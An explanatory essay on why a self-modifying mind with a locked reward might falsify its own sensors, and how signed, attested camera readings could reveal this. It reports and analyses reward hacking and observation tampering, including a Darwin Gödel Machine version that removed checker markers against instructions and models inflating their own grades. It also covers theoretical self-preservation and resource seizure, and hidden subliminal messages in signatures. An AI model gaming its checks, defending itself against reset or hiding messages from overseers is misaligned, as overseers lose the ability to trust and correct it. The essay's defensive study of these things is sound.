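# Attested senses for self-modifying minds: proving where observations come from

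## What does it mean to attest what a mind perceives?

Attesting an observation means supplying evidence, which others can check, of which device recorded it and what code that device was running. Network operators use such evidence to decide which machines to let onto a network. A more speculative use is for self-modifying minds, which are artificial or emulated minds that can change their own code, memories or motives. The builders of such a mind may lock one component, its reward or goal, so that the mind cannot edit it. The mind can still influence what reaches that component, so a false observation may satisfy the goal as well as a true one. The safeguards designers have proposed all try to protect the observations, but it is hard to know whether any would hold against a very capable mind.

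### Minds that edit themselves

Simple self-modifying systems already exist. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run software. In each round, an agent studies logs of its attempts at test problems, proposes an improvement to itself and writes it into its own code. The system scores the new version on coding problems and adds it to an archive if it can still edit software. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents rewrote their tools and working methods, but the language model stayed frozen. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several related systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its own tools while running. Digital people, human-like minds that run as software,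 remain hypothetical. In principle they could also modify themselves, since their memories and motives would be stored data.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) treats each action of a self-modifying agent as having two parts. One part affects the outside world. The other sets what the agent will be at the next step, by choosing either its next policy (the rule by which it picks actions) or its next utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is). In this model, locking the reward means that the agent can change its policy but not its utility function. The minds discussed here have more freedom than the model's policy-modifying agent, which cannot edit its beliefs, because they can also rewrite their memories and their picture of the world.

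### The greenhouse and the gap

Suppose a digital mind tends a greenhouse. It controls the irrigation, the vents and a pair of robot arms, and it can rewrite nearly all of its own software. Its builders have locked one component, a reward that gives one point an hour for every living plant the cameras show. The builders want living plants, but the component counts plants in pictures, and the mind can greatly influence those pictures.

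Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make this gap precise for agents that act to maximize a reward. In slightly simplified notation, let *S* be the state of the world, *c* the condition of the equipment that observes it, *O* the resulting observation and *R* the reward. Then

*O* = *f*(*S*, *c*) and *R* = *g*(*O*).

Locking the reward fixes *g* but not *c*. An agent can therefore raise *R* in the intended way, by improving *S*, or change *c* so that a poor *S* yields a favorable *O*. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second route with a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call the extreme case a "delusion box", a device through which an agent writes its own inputs.

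Some changes to *c* are legitimate. When the greenhouse mind swivels a camera, the relation between plants and pictures changes, but nobody would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only when it pushes the relation outside its intended range. They also measure the relation against the features that matter for the task. If the mind holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still records whatever is in front of it, so in one sense the camera hasn't changed, but the link between the recording and the health of the plants has.

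Something close to this happened when Zhang and colleagues ran their machine on a different goal: stopping the language model from inventing tool results, such as the output of a test it had never run. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever a tool really ran, and a checking program, hidden from the agents, searched the model's own prose for imitations of those markers. One version reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had left the scoring rule unchanged but, against instructions, had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the checker had nothing to find and the original fault remained. The runner-up, which had made real progress on the problem, scored 1.67. A comment in the altered code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, so it may have been tidying rather than a deliberate attempt to raise the score, but a process that selects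 on score would favor it either way.

### One observation, from leaf to reward

The sensory channel is the whole path from an event in the world to the part of the mind that uses the reading. In the greenhouse, it runs from a tomato plant on bench 7 to the locked reward, and false information can enter at several points along the way.

| Stage | What normally happens | How a falsehood can enter |
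|---|---|---|
| Plant | Light reflects off the leaves | A plastic plant stands in the pot |
| Lens | The lens focuses the light | Someone tapes a photograph over the glass |
| Sensor chip | The chip turns light into numbers | A fault, or altered code on the chip, produces wrong numbers |
| Wire | The numbers travel to a computer | A device on the line substitutes last month's images |
| Software | Programs decode the image and pick out plants | An edit relabels brown leaves as green |
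| World model | The mind combines the image with its memories and estimates that the plant is alive | The mind alters a memory, or changes what its estimates stand for |
| Locked reward | The component pays for each plant estimated to be alive | The component works correctly on a false estimate |

Observation tampering covers any change in what the observation channel reports that does not bring about the state of the world it is supposed to report. The change can be deliberate or accidental, since both kinds can enter the channel at the same points. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated flight-control system repeatedly pushed the nose down in 2018 because of faulty sensor data.

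The plastic plant is an awkward case because all the equipment, from the sensor onward, works properly. It is a staged scene, a physical arrangement that leads a working sensor to report something misleading.

The world model is the mind's internal representation of how things are and how they will respond to its actions. Falsehood can enter there in a less obvious way. Everitt and colleagues point out that two models may encode the same belief differently. One might represent 90% confidence that a plant is alive as (0.9, 0.1), with "alive" first, while another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9), with "dead" first. If the reward component is built to read the first format and the mind switches to the second, the component will reward dead plants, even though every camera works and no belief is mistaken.

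### Hashes, signatures and keys

Cryptography is most useful in the middle of the channel, after the sensor chip has produced numbers and before a program reads them. Its basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different hash. Simpler checks miss many changes. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of a one-bit parity check, which detects an odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number. Someone looking for two files with the same *N*-bit hash should expect to try roughly 2^(*N*/2) files, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit hash, which is too many to try in practice.

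A hash alone can't prove where an image came from, since anyone who swaps the image can compute a new hash for the substitute. Digital signatures address this with a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the camera, which uses it to compute a signature from the hash of each image. Anyone with the public key, which can be shared freely, can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. An older method uses a single shared key for both signing and checking. It suits the greenhouse badly because a mind that held the key to check its cameras could also forge their readings.

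Authentication here means proof that a message came from the holder of a given key and that nobody altered it afterwards. Shirey distinguishes the integrity of data, which concerns whether the values have stayed the same, from the correctness of what they represent and the trustworthiness of their source. For example, a valid signature on an image of a plant does not show whether the plant is real or plastic.

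Attestation goes further than authentication by supplying signed evidence of which device and which code produced a reading. Suppose someone installs new software in the camera on bench 7 that paints every leaf green. If the camera still signs with its old key, its images pass authentication, but a sound attestation would reveal the unfamiliar code. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard vocabulary for this. An attester, here the camera, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party, here the reward component, acts on the result. The manufacturer usually vouches that the camera can produce its evidence securely. The process depends on a root of trust, typically a key in protected hardware, which everyone has to assume is sound because it produces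 no evidence about itself.

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of an observation. For example, a record might show that the camera on bench 7 took an image at nine o'clock, one program cropped it, and another counted the plants. A tamper-evident camera retains a trace of any interference, such as a broken seal on its casing, but this helps only if somebody checks for it. A tamper-resistant camera is hard to interfere with, for example because it sits in a welded steel box. A camera can have either property without the other.

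### Who wants the check, and who should run it

The verifier is the person, device or program that checks attestations and decides what to do when a check fails. Birkholz and colleagues describe trust as a choice that one party makes about another system, and they allow one machine to play several roles at once. Whether that is wise depends on who is guarding against whom.

The mind may want to guard against outsiders. A competitor might feed it images of healthy plants while the real ones dry out, or plant instructions in its incoming data, as attackers already do when they hide commands for AI assistants in emails and web pages. The damage to a self-modifying mind can outlast the attack. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes how an outsider could poison the test problems given to a Darwin Gödel Machine so that it writes insecure code and then rewrites itself to keep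 doing so. The mind can be its own verifier against outsiders because it wants the truth about its plants. It can hold the cameras' public keys and ignore any image that fails the signature check.

A mind may also want protection from its own later edits, since a future version might break the link between pictures and plants while speeding up its vision software. Some theory supports this caution. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves, for one class of formal agents, that an agent which judges possible edits by its present utility function will not choose to change that function. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent with a fixed reward function can have a similar reason to preserve its world model, because a different model could change what gets rewarded. A verifier that runs as ordinary code inside the mind would not help, since the later version could edit that too. The check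 has to sit somewhere the current mind can inspect but later versions cannot alter, such as a separate chip with read-only memory, or a trustee. It must also allow real improvements, or the mind could never replace its first vision software.

The owners of the greenhouse, regulators, or other minds that trade with this one may want protection against the mind itself. They need a verifier that the mind does not run and private keys that it cannot reach. They also have to worry about physical tampering, which is a much milder problem in the other two cases. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, which is why people may trust equipment on their own premises and distrust the same equipment in someone else's possession. The greenhouse mind has robot arms within reach of every camera, so from the owners' point of view the cameras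 are in someone else's possession.

These aims can conflict. If only the owners control the cameras' keys, they are better protected against the mind, but they could also sign false images and the mind would have no way to tell. That would be a serious power for anyone else to hold over a digital person.

There are three kinds of proposed safeguard. Signed readings give each sensor its own key, so that a verifier can tell which device produced a reading and whether anything changed it on the way. Outside cross-checks look for disagreement between the mind's picture of the world and other sensors, or predictions that the mind does not control. Separated perception puts a barrier between the sensory channel and the parts that the mind may edit, so that the mind can use the cameras' output but cannot rewrite the software behind it. The essay on Schneier on Security recommends something like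 each of these for ordinary AI systems: signatures on sensor data, varied input channels and separate compartments. Most of the failures it lists came from accidents or outside attackers, but the greenhouse mind would be an insider with access to the equipment.

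## Why would a mind with a locked reward falsify its own senses?

The greenhouse mind can reach its cameras, but it needs a reason to falsify them. A mind that only maximizes its locked reward has no direct interest in the plants. The strength of its motive to tamper depends largely on what it would lose by deceiving itself.

### A box that rewrites observations

In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied this motive in idealized agents with unlimited computing power. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings in two. An inner environment, which stands for the world the designers care about, produces an observation *e*. The delusion box then applies a function *d*, and the agent receives

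*o* = *d*(*e*).

At first, *d* changes nothing. But one part of each action the agent takes acts on the inner environment, and the other supplies a new program for *d*. The agent has to discover the box by exploring. In the greenhouse, *e* might be the true camera image, and a new *d* might paint every leaf in it green.

Ring and Orseau give the same box to four agents that differ in what they value and how far ahead they look. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems, so their reasoning is worth examining closely.

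The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much as it can. If the box exists, the agent can program it to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let *P*(DB) be the probability that the agent assigns to having a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *P*(DB) per step, since it pays in full if the box exists and can't pay less than zero otherwise. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P*(DB) × *r̄* + (1 − *P*(DB)) × 1, on the generous assumption that honest work earns a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

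*P*(DB) > *P*(DB) × *r̄* + 1 − *P*(DB),

which rearranges to

*P*(DB) > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

If honest gardening earns half the maximum reward (*r̄* = 0.5), the mind will use the box by the time it is about 67% confident that it has one. If honest gardening earns 90% of the maximum, the figure is about 91%. A successful gardener has less to gain from cheating, so it needs to be surer that cheating will work.

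These figures are upper bounds, and the real thresholds could be much lower. If honest work earns *r̄* whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the thresholds fall to 50% and 90%. If a failed attempt wastes only one step and the mind can then go back to its plants, even a small chance of success may justify trying. The greenhouse mind could alter one camera for one hour to find out whether tampering works.

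### Agents with other goals

Having a definite goal instead of a reward does not protect Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, because it judges success from its observations alone. The agent receives utility only once, when its observations satisfy its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It uses the box once *P*(DB) exceeds 2^(*f* − *h*), where *f* is the number of steps needed to fake success and *h* the number needed to achieve it honestly. If faking takes three steps and honest success takes ten, a confidence of about 0.8% is enough.

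The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It often mispredicts the world, so once it believes a box probably exists, it programs the box to output something perfectly regular. In the greenhouse, that might be the same image every hour.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. Its goal is to rule out possible worlds, and it learns most from observations it did not expect. If it uses the box to feed itself data it chose, it learns nothing more about the inner environment, so the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently. Ring and Orseau suggest that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. That goal alone would do little to protect the tomatoes in the greenhouse, though, since the agent might learn a great deal by killing them.

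Careful self-modification does not solve the problem either. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, a proposed design that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is useful, could still use the box. Its proofs would concern the reward it expects to observe, and the box increases that reward.

### Why a deluded agent would still defend itself

Ring and Orseau argue that a mind with a permanently perfect reward would not become harmless. They place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it, and compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

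The comparison is exact in a simple case where the agent's code can change into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero. An optimal reward-seeker sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact and gets 0 after the change. Reward and survival therefore coincide at every step, so the optimal reward-seeker and the optimal survival-seeker behave identically.

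The argument strictly covers only this special case, and only agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to behave the same way but do not prove it. The underlying point is still fairly robust, because a greenhouse mind with falsified cameras would no longer need tomatoes but would still need electricity, working hardware and owners who did not reset it. The goal-seeking agent faces a similar problem and might hide, remove threats or negotiate so that it could use its box safely.

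### Fake diamonds and the cost of going blind

Tampering is unusually easy for the reward-seeker in this model, because it can alter the reward part of its observation and leave the rest intact. Most tampering would affect other parts of the observation too, as when a photograph taped over a camera lens also hides a leaking hose.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and it earns reward for the diamonds that appear in its latest view of a goal area. Two special tiles elsewhere in the grid alter what the agent sees. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to its view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures stuck to a camera lens, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. Pushing the grid's one real diamond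 to the goal area takes only two moves, but the agent earns more by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

The agent faces the same choice as the greenhouse mind, between improving the world and altering the equipment that observes it. The intended causal path is

action → world → observation → reward

and the tampering path is

action → equipment → observation → reward.

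An agent that cares only about the last item has no reason to prefer the first path. Everitt and colleagues formally claim only that a standard reward-maximizing agent may have an incentive to tamper with its inputs. If a diagram contains no path through the equipment, the agent cannot gain reward by influencing the equipment. If there is a path, the agent *may* gain from tampering, but the effect could also be too weak to matter.

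In principle, a reward could be designed to avoid the problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward based on the agent's whole history could be given only for one exact sequence of moves, which in this grid is one step up, one step right and then stop. But anyone who knew the right moves in advance could program them directly. Everitt and colleagues also consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations, which raises other problems.

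The agent also has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it uses them to choose actions that lead to later reward. If the greenhouse mind steers its robot arms by the same images that determine its reward, falsifying those images could cause it to miss a fire or break its own equipment. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using the same observations for planning and reward somewhat reduces the incentive to tamper, and that using separate observations removes this restraint.

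The obvious way to protect the locked reward is to give it its own sealed cameras. This makes tampering harder but also more attractive, because the mind could falsify the reward's input without losing sight of anything it needs. Sharing cameras may not restrain the mind much either if it can rewrite its own software. It could copy each image, keep the true version for planning and send an altered version to the reward. The risk of blinding itself deters the mind only if it can't split the channel in this way.

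### Can a mind learn what its reward stands for?

Both models assume that the agent maximizes reward as it arrives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns about its goal from observations can't reliably work out what the reward was supposed to stand for and pursue that instead. When its designers send a high reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

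In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent can form at least two hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit all the agent's past data. To test them, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will drop the distal hypothesis and start to maximize the number the camera sees.

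The magic box assumes away any difficulty in measuring how good the world is, and the argument is meant to show that things can go wrong even then. The argument rests on six further assumptions, which Cohen sets out in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person | It does a narrow job by habit and never needs to ask where reward comes from |
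| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Its designers make it very cautious, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no large built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis | It has only ever dealt with a simple world, such as a chessboard |
| Testing the two hypotheses costs little | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| If no conceivable theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it | Its builders seal it in a room with its operator until the task ends |
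| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one where winning is possible | Greater intelligence gives it less of an advantage than expected |

The first four assumptions are enough to give the agent a motive to take over its reward. The last two concern whether it would succeed, and they lead to Cohen's much stronger conclusion that such an agent would seize as many resources as it could to protect the reward from interference.

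The third assumption is probably the most open to dispute. Cohen accepts that it would fail for a program that has seen nothing but chess, since "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer that simulates chess". But an agent that already needs to understand cameras and computers for its job has very little to add to reach the proximal hypothesis. In the essay, Cohen gives odds that are deliberately optimistic and based on judgment rather than measurement. They are 25% that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents whose makers do not try to avoid the problem, and 3% that it fails for at least 90% of them.

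A locked reward can make the experiment with the paper unnecessary. If the greenhouse mind can read the component's code, it can see that the code counts plants in pictures. Cohen argues in the essay that an agent with such a known reward function would try to control the observations the function receives.

### Does the mind want its reward?

The most fundamental reply to Cohen is that a mind trained with rewards need not want them. The interview covers a version of this objection from the researcher Alex Turner, who wrote *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. On this view, training is more like breeding dogs than giving them treats. The breeder keeps the dogs that do best, but the dogs may know nothing about the breeder's standards. Training might likewise produce a greenhouse mind that cares about tomatoes but not about its reward component's output.

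Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out early in each game what earns points and then pursue it. It must therefore treat the score as evidence about its goal, and it could try to interfere with that evidence. Cohen also thinks that part of the dispute is verbal. He describes a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, while his critics would say it wants to win.

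The reply works well for a mind that has to keep learning new goals as it works. It is weaker for a mind whose goals settled during training, because understanding how to get reward is different from wanting it. Many people know that a drug would feel wonderful and still have no wish to take it. Cohen responds that people are a poor comparison, since many of their drives are innate rather than learned through reinforcement. That may be right about people, but it also suggests that a locked reward might not control a digital person's behavior, since it would be one motive among many, and some of the others might concern the real world.

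Whether the mind has reason to falsify its senses therefore depends on how the locked component is connected to the rest of it. A mind that chooses its actions by how much they will raise the component's output has a strong reason to tamper, but the case is much less clear if the component only shaped the mind in the past.

Builders might also try to train the agent not to falsify its senses, by staging fake readings and telling it that those rewards do not count. Cohen doubts this is a simple fix. If the operators press a button to mark a reward as invalid, the agent can change its hypothesis to "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button". But each correction makes the proximal hypothesis a little more complicated, and Cohen thinks it would be worth studying whether enough corrections could make the agent dismiss it.

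Another option is to make the mind short-sighted. An agent that cares about only its next five rewards has little time for experiments. This helps less when tampering is quick, and it rules out the long-term planning that many owners would want.

### What trained systems have done

Experiments with trained systems can help check these arguments, though most involve far simpler systems. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test very like the greenhouse. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the plants that *look* watered, while a separate score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are. If the agent steps onto a cell containing a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant appears watered. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning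 algorithms on this and several other puzzles where the reward and the hidden score differ. The algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, since nothing tells the agent that the bucket doesn't actually water the plants.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the tomato puzzle to four language models without further training. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible score of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.72 and 3.64. One version of Qwen3 had a smaller gap, and another scored 5.01 on both measures. Çağatan and Zhao consider the larger gaps consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but the gaps are weak evidence of a motive. The prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, so a model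 might have wandered into the bucket by chance. The best possible visible score was about 55, and a model that set out to exploit the bucket should have scored much closer to that.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests more directly what happens when a model controls its own reward. It begins with a short proof. Suppose one tampering action is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions earn at most a smaller amount *r*. Tampering then beats any honest action by at least 1 − *r*, however little the agent values future reward. Making an agent short-sighted therefore helps only when tampering takes time to discover or carry out.

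Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The model graded itself in both of the last two conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of controlling the reward.

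The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grades set its reward, the reward reached about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 when grades set the reward. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right.

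The overconfidence in the honest condition may be partly an artifact, because the accuracy measure for summaries counts word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few words with it. The difference between the two conditions is harder to dismiss, but it does not show that the models understood what they were doing. The training method reinforces outputs that get more reward than usual, so a model that happens to write a high grade will write more of them. A greenhouse mind could likewise drift into falsifying its camera images without planning to, if each small change that made the images look better also raised its reward.

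Similar failures appear when the self-assessment is less crude. One common method has a model answer the same question many times and rewards it for agreeing with the majority. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares this method with training on the correct answers. At first, the majority vote did as well or better on three benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model produced near-random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. Because the answers no longer depended on the problems, they agreed with one another perfectly. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker does something close to this when it replaces its observations of the world with something regular.

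There is less evidence that models tamper when training does not reward it so directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behavior. The review treats this as a weak positive signal because the training was artificial. A locked reward would have blocked that edit, but not an attempt to alter the reward's inputs.

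*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned, after long training, to write wrong solutions that its evaluator would accept as correct. Giving the evaluator the true answer for only 1% of the prompts prevented this. This result suggests that the greenhouse's owners might not need to inspect every plant, as long as the mind can't tell which ones they will inspect.

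## How does a sensor prove that a reading is its own?

The greenhouse mind carries every image from its cameras to its locked reward, so it could change any of them on the way. Its owners can detect such changes if each camera signs its images before the mind handles them. The signature also has to cover evidence that the image is recent and that the camera was running the right software.

### What the camera signs

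A small protected chip inside the camera on bench 7 first generates the camera's key pair. Manufacturers can also inject a key from outside. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) describes this for the trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in many computers. Someone at the factory could keep a copy of an injected key, which is a good reason to prefer one made inside the chip.

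The mind could generate its own key pair and present the public key as the camera's. The manufacturer prevents this by signing a certificate, a short statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine camera. The owners record which camera sits on which bench.

When the verifier wants an image, it sends the camera a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The camera has to include the number in its signed reply, so nobody could have prepared the reply in advance. This only shows that the signature is new. A badly designed camera might attach a new number to a stored image, so the verifier also needs to know that the camera's software takes the picture after the challenge arrives. Birkholz and colleagues list synchronized clocks and epoch identifiers as alternatives to challenges. Epoch identifiers are values that a trusted source periodically sends to many devices. Clocks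 suit a sensor that transmits continuously, but somebody has to protect the clock.

The camera also keeps a counter, which goes up by one with each image and can't go back down.

Next comes a measurement, which in this setting means a hash of the software that the camera has loaded. Saroiu and Wolman (2014), in *Trusted sensors*, a patent, describe how a TPM builds one up while a device starts. A register in the chip begins empty. Before each piece of software runs, the piece already running hashes it, and the chip combines that hash with the register's old value *r* to get a new value:

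*r*′ = *H*(*r*, *H*(code)).

By the time the camera is ready, the register's value depends on which software ran and in what order. A malicious program can add to the register but can't feasibly bring it back to the approved value. No earlier code checks the code that takes the first measurement, so that code belongs to the root of trust. The measurement covers only what the camera loaded, so it doesn't change if an attacker later exploits a bug in approved software.

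Liu and colleagues include the sensor's settings in what is signed. The settings matter because some GPS receivers have a simulation mode that reports invented positions, and a signature on one of those positions would be valid. In their camera design, the signature covers the picture and settings such as exposure, white balance and color saturation. The greenhouse owners would want this too, since high saturation could make a yellowing plant look greener.

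The camera puts all of this into a record,

*m* = (*H*(image), challenge, counter, measurement, settings),

and signs *H*(*m*) with its private key. It then sends out the image, the record, the signature and its certificate.

### One image from bench 7

The greenhouse verifier runs on a separate computer that the mind can't edit, but its messages travel over the mind's network. At nine o'clock, the verifier sends the challenge 58213 to bench 7. The camera takes a picture and produces the following record (a real challenge and real hashes would be much longer).

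| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Hash of the image | a91f |
| Challenge | 58213 |
| Counter | 4,182 |
| Measurement of the software | 6c07 |
| Settings | Automatic white balance, medium saturation |

The verifier then makes six checks in order.

1. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate, and looks up the public key to make sure that it belongs to bench 7.
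2. It uses that key to check the camera's signature on the record.
3. It hashes the image and compares the result with a91f.
4. It confirms that the challenge is 58213 and that the reply arrived in time, say within two seconds.
5. It compares the counter with 4,181, the last number it accepted from this camera.
6. It looks up the measurement and the settings in a list that the owners have approved.

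The verifier has to check the signature early, because until it passes, anyone could have written the rest of the record. If all six checks succeed, the verifier gives the image directly to the locked reward. It can't just report that the image passed and leave the mind to deliver it, because the mind could then substitute another image.

A signature also fails if anyone changes the image for a good reason, such as cropping it to save space. Liu and colleagues solve this by running the cropping program in a protected environment, where nobody can alter its code while it runs. The program checks the original signature before it crops the image. The program that counts living plants would need to run the same way, because otherwise the mind could leave the image alone and change the count.

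### Linking one reading to the next

The camera can protect a whole series of images by also including in each record the hash of the record before it. Suppose record 4,181 hashes to 3be2. Record 4,182 then contains 3be2 and hashes to d750, and record 4,183 contains d750. If the mind deletes record 4,182, the hash stored in record 4,183 no longer matches the record that now comes before it. The mind could fix the mismatch only by changing record 4,183, and it would need the camera's private key to sign the altered version.

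The counter alone would have revealed that gap, but the chain also makes changes to the contents of old records detectable. The owners can leave the archive with the mind and keep only the hash of the latest record. To alter one old image, the mind would have to change every later record too, and the last one would no longer match the owners' hash. This protection lasts even if the mind later steals the camera's key.

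| What the mind does | How the verifier can tell |
|---|---|
| Edits an image so that brown leaves look green | The image does not match the signed hash |
| Answers a challenge with last month's image | The challenge is wrong and the counter is too low |
| Deletes an image from the middle of a series | The counter skips a number and the next link fails |
| Swaps the order of two images | The counter runs backward and the links fail |
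| Presents an image of bench 3 as bench 7 | The certificate belongs to another camera |
| Withholds the latest image | The challenge goes unanswered |

Missing images are the hardest case. If the verifier receives records 4,181 and 4,183, and the camera works as its attestation indicates, the camera must have made record 4,182. The owners still don't know what that image showed, or whether the mind deleted it or a cable failed. They know even less when the latest image is missing, because the camera may never have taken it.

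The owners therefore need a rule for missing images that does not depend on the cause. Suppose the greenhouse holds 40 healthy plants, which earn the mind 40 points an hour. If the verifier reuses the last good image when a new one fails to arrive, the mind can unplug the camera, let every plant die and keep collecting 40 points an hour. If missing images earn nothing, the mind gains nothing by withholding them, but a competitor can make it lose 40 points an hour by cutting the cable, even though its plants are healthy. The second rule is probably better for the owners, but it would be harsh on a digital person, who could suffer for somebody else's sabotage.

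The verifier should also request images at times the mind can't predict. If the mind chooses the times, it can take pictures only when they would make it look good, and the series will still have no missing numbers.

### Seismic stations on a rival's territory

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a very similar problem decades earlier. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, one country (the monitor) might install seismic sensors on the territory of another (the host). The host controls the site, so it could alter the data to hide a test. The host also has reason to distrust the monitor, whose equipment might send out military secrets along with the seismic data.

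Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985) why ordinary encryption does not satisfy both sides. Suppose each message has 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros, and the sensor encrypts all 64 bits. The monitor decrypts what it receives and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. Somebody without the key can do no better than guess, and since only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages are acceptable, a guess succeeds with probability

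2^48 / 2^64 = 1/65,536.

This protects the monitor, but the host can't see what is leaving its territory. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, giving it to the host in advance would let the host read the messages, but also let it encrypt false data. The monitor could instead hand over each key after sending the message, but then the host would have to let every message out before reading it.

Using different keys for encryption and decryption removes the conflict. The host receives the decryption key in advance and reads every message before forwarding it, but can't forge one because the encryption key stays in the sensor. A modern camera does the same thing more simply by sending its image unencrypted with a signature attached. A digital person living among attested cameras would be in the host's position, and could reasonably insist on reading everything the cameras sent out about them.

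Simmons also found that reading every message might not be enough. In many signature schemes, one message has a large number of valid signatures, and the choice among them can carry a hidden message. His example from a scheme by ElGamal shows how. The signer has a private key *u* and publishes a prime *p* and a number *w*. To sign a message *m*, it normally picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *w*^*r* (mod *p*), and finds the *y* for which

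*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). To hide a message *m*\*, the signer uses *m*\* in place of the random *r*. The signature passes the usual check, but an accomplice who knows *u* can recover the hidden message by computing

*m*\* = *y*^(−1) (*m* − *ux*) (mod *p* − 1).

The hidden message can be as long as the open one. A scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message prevents this trick.

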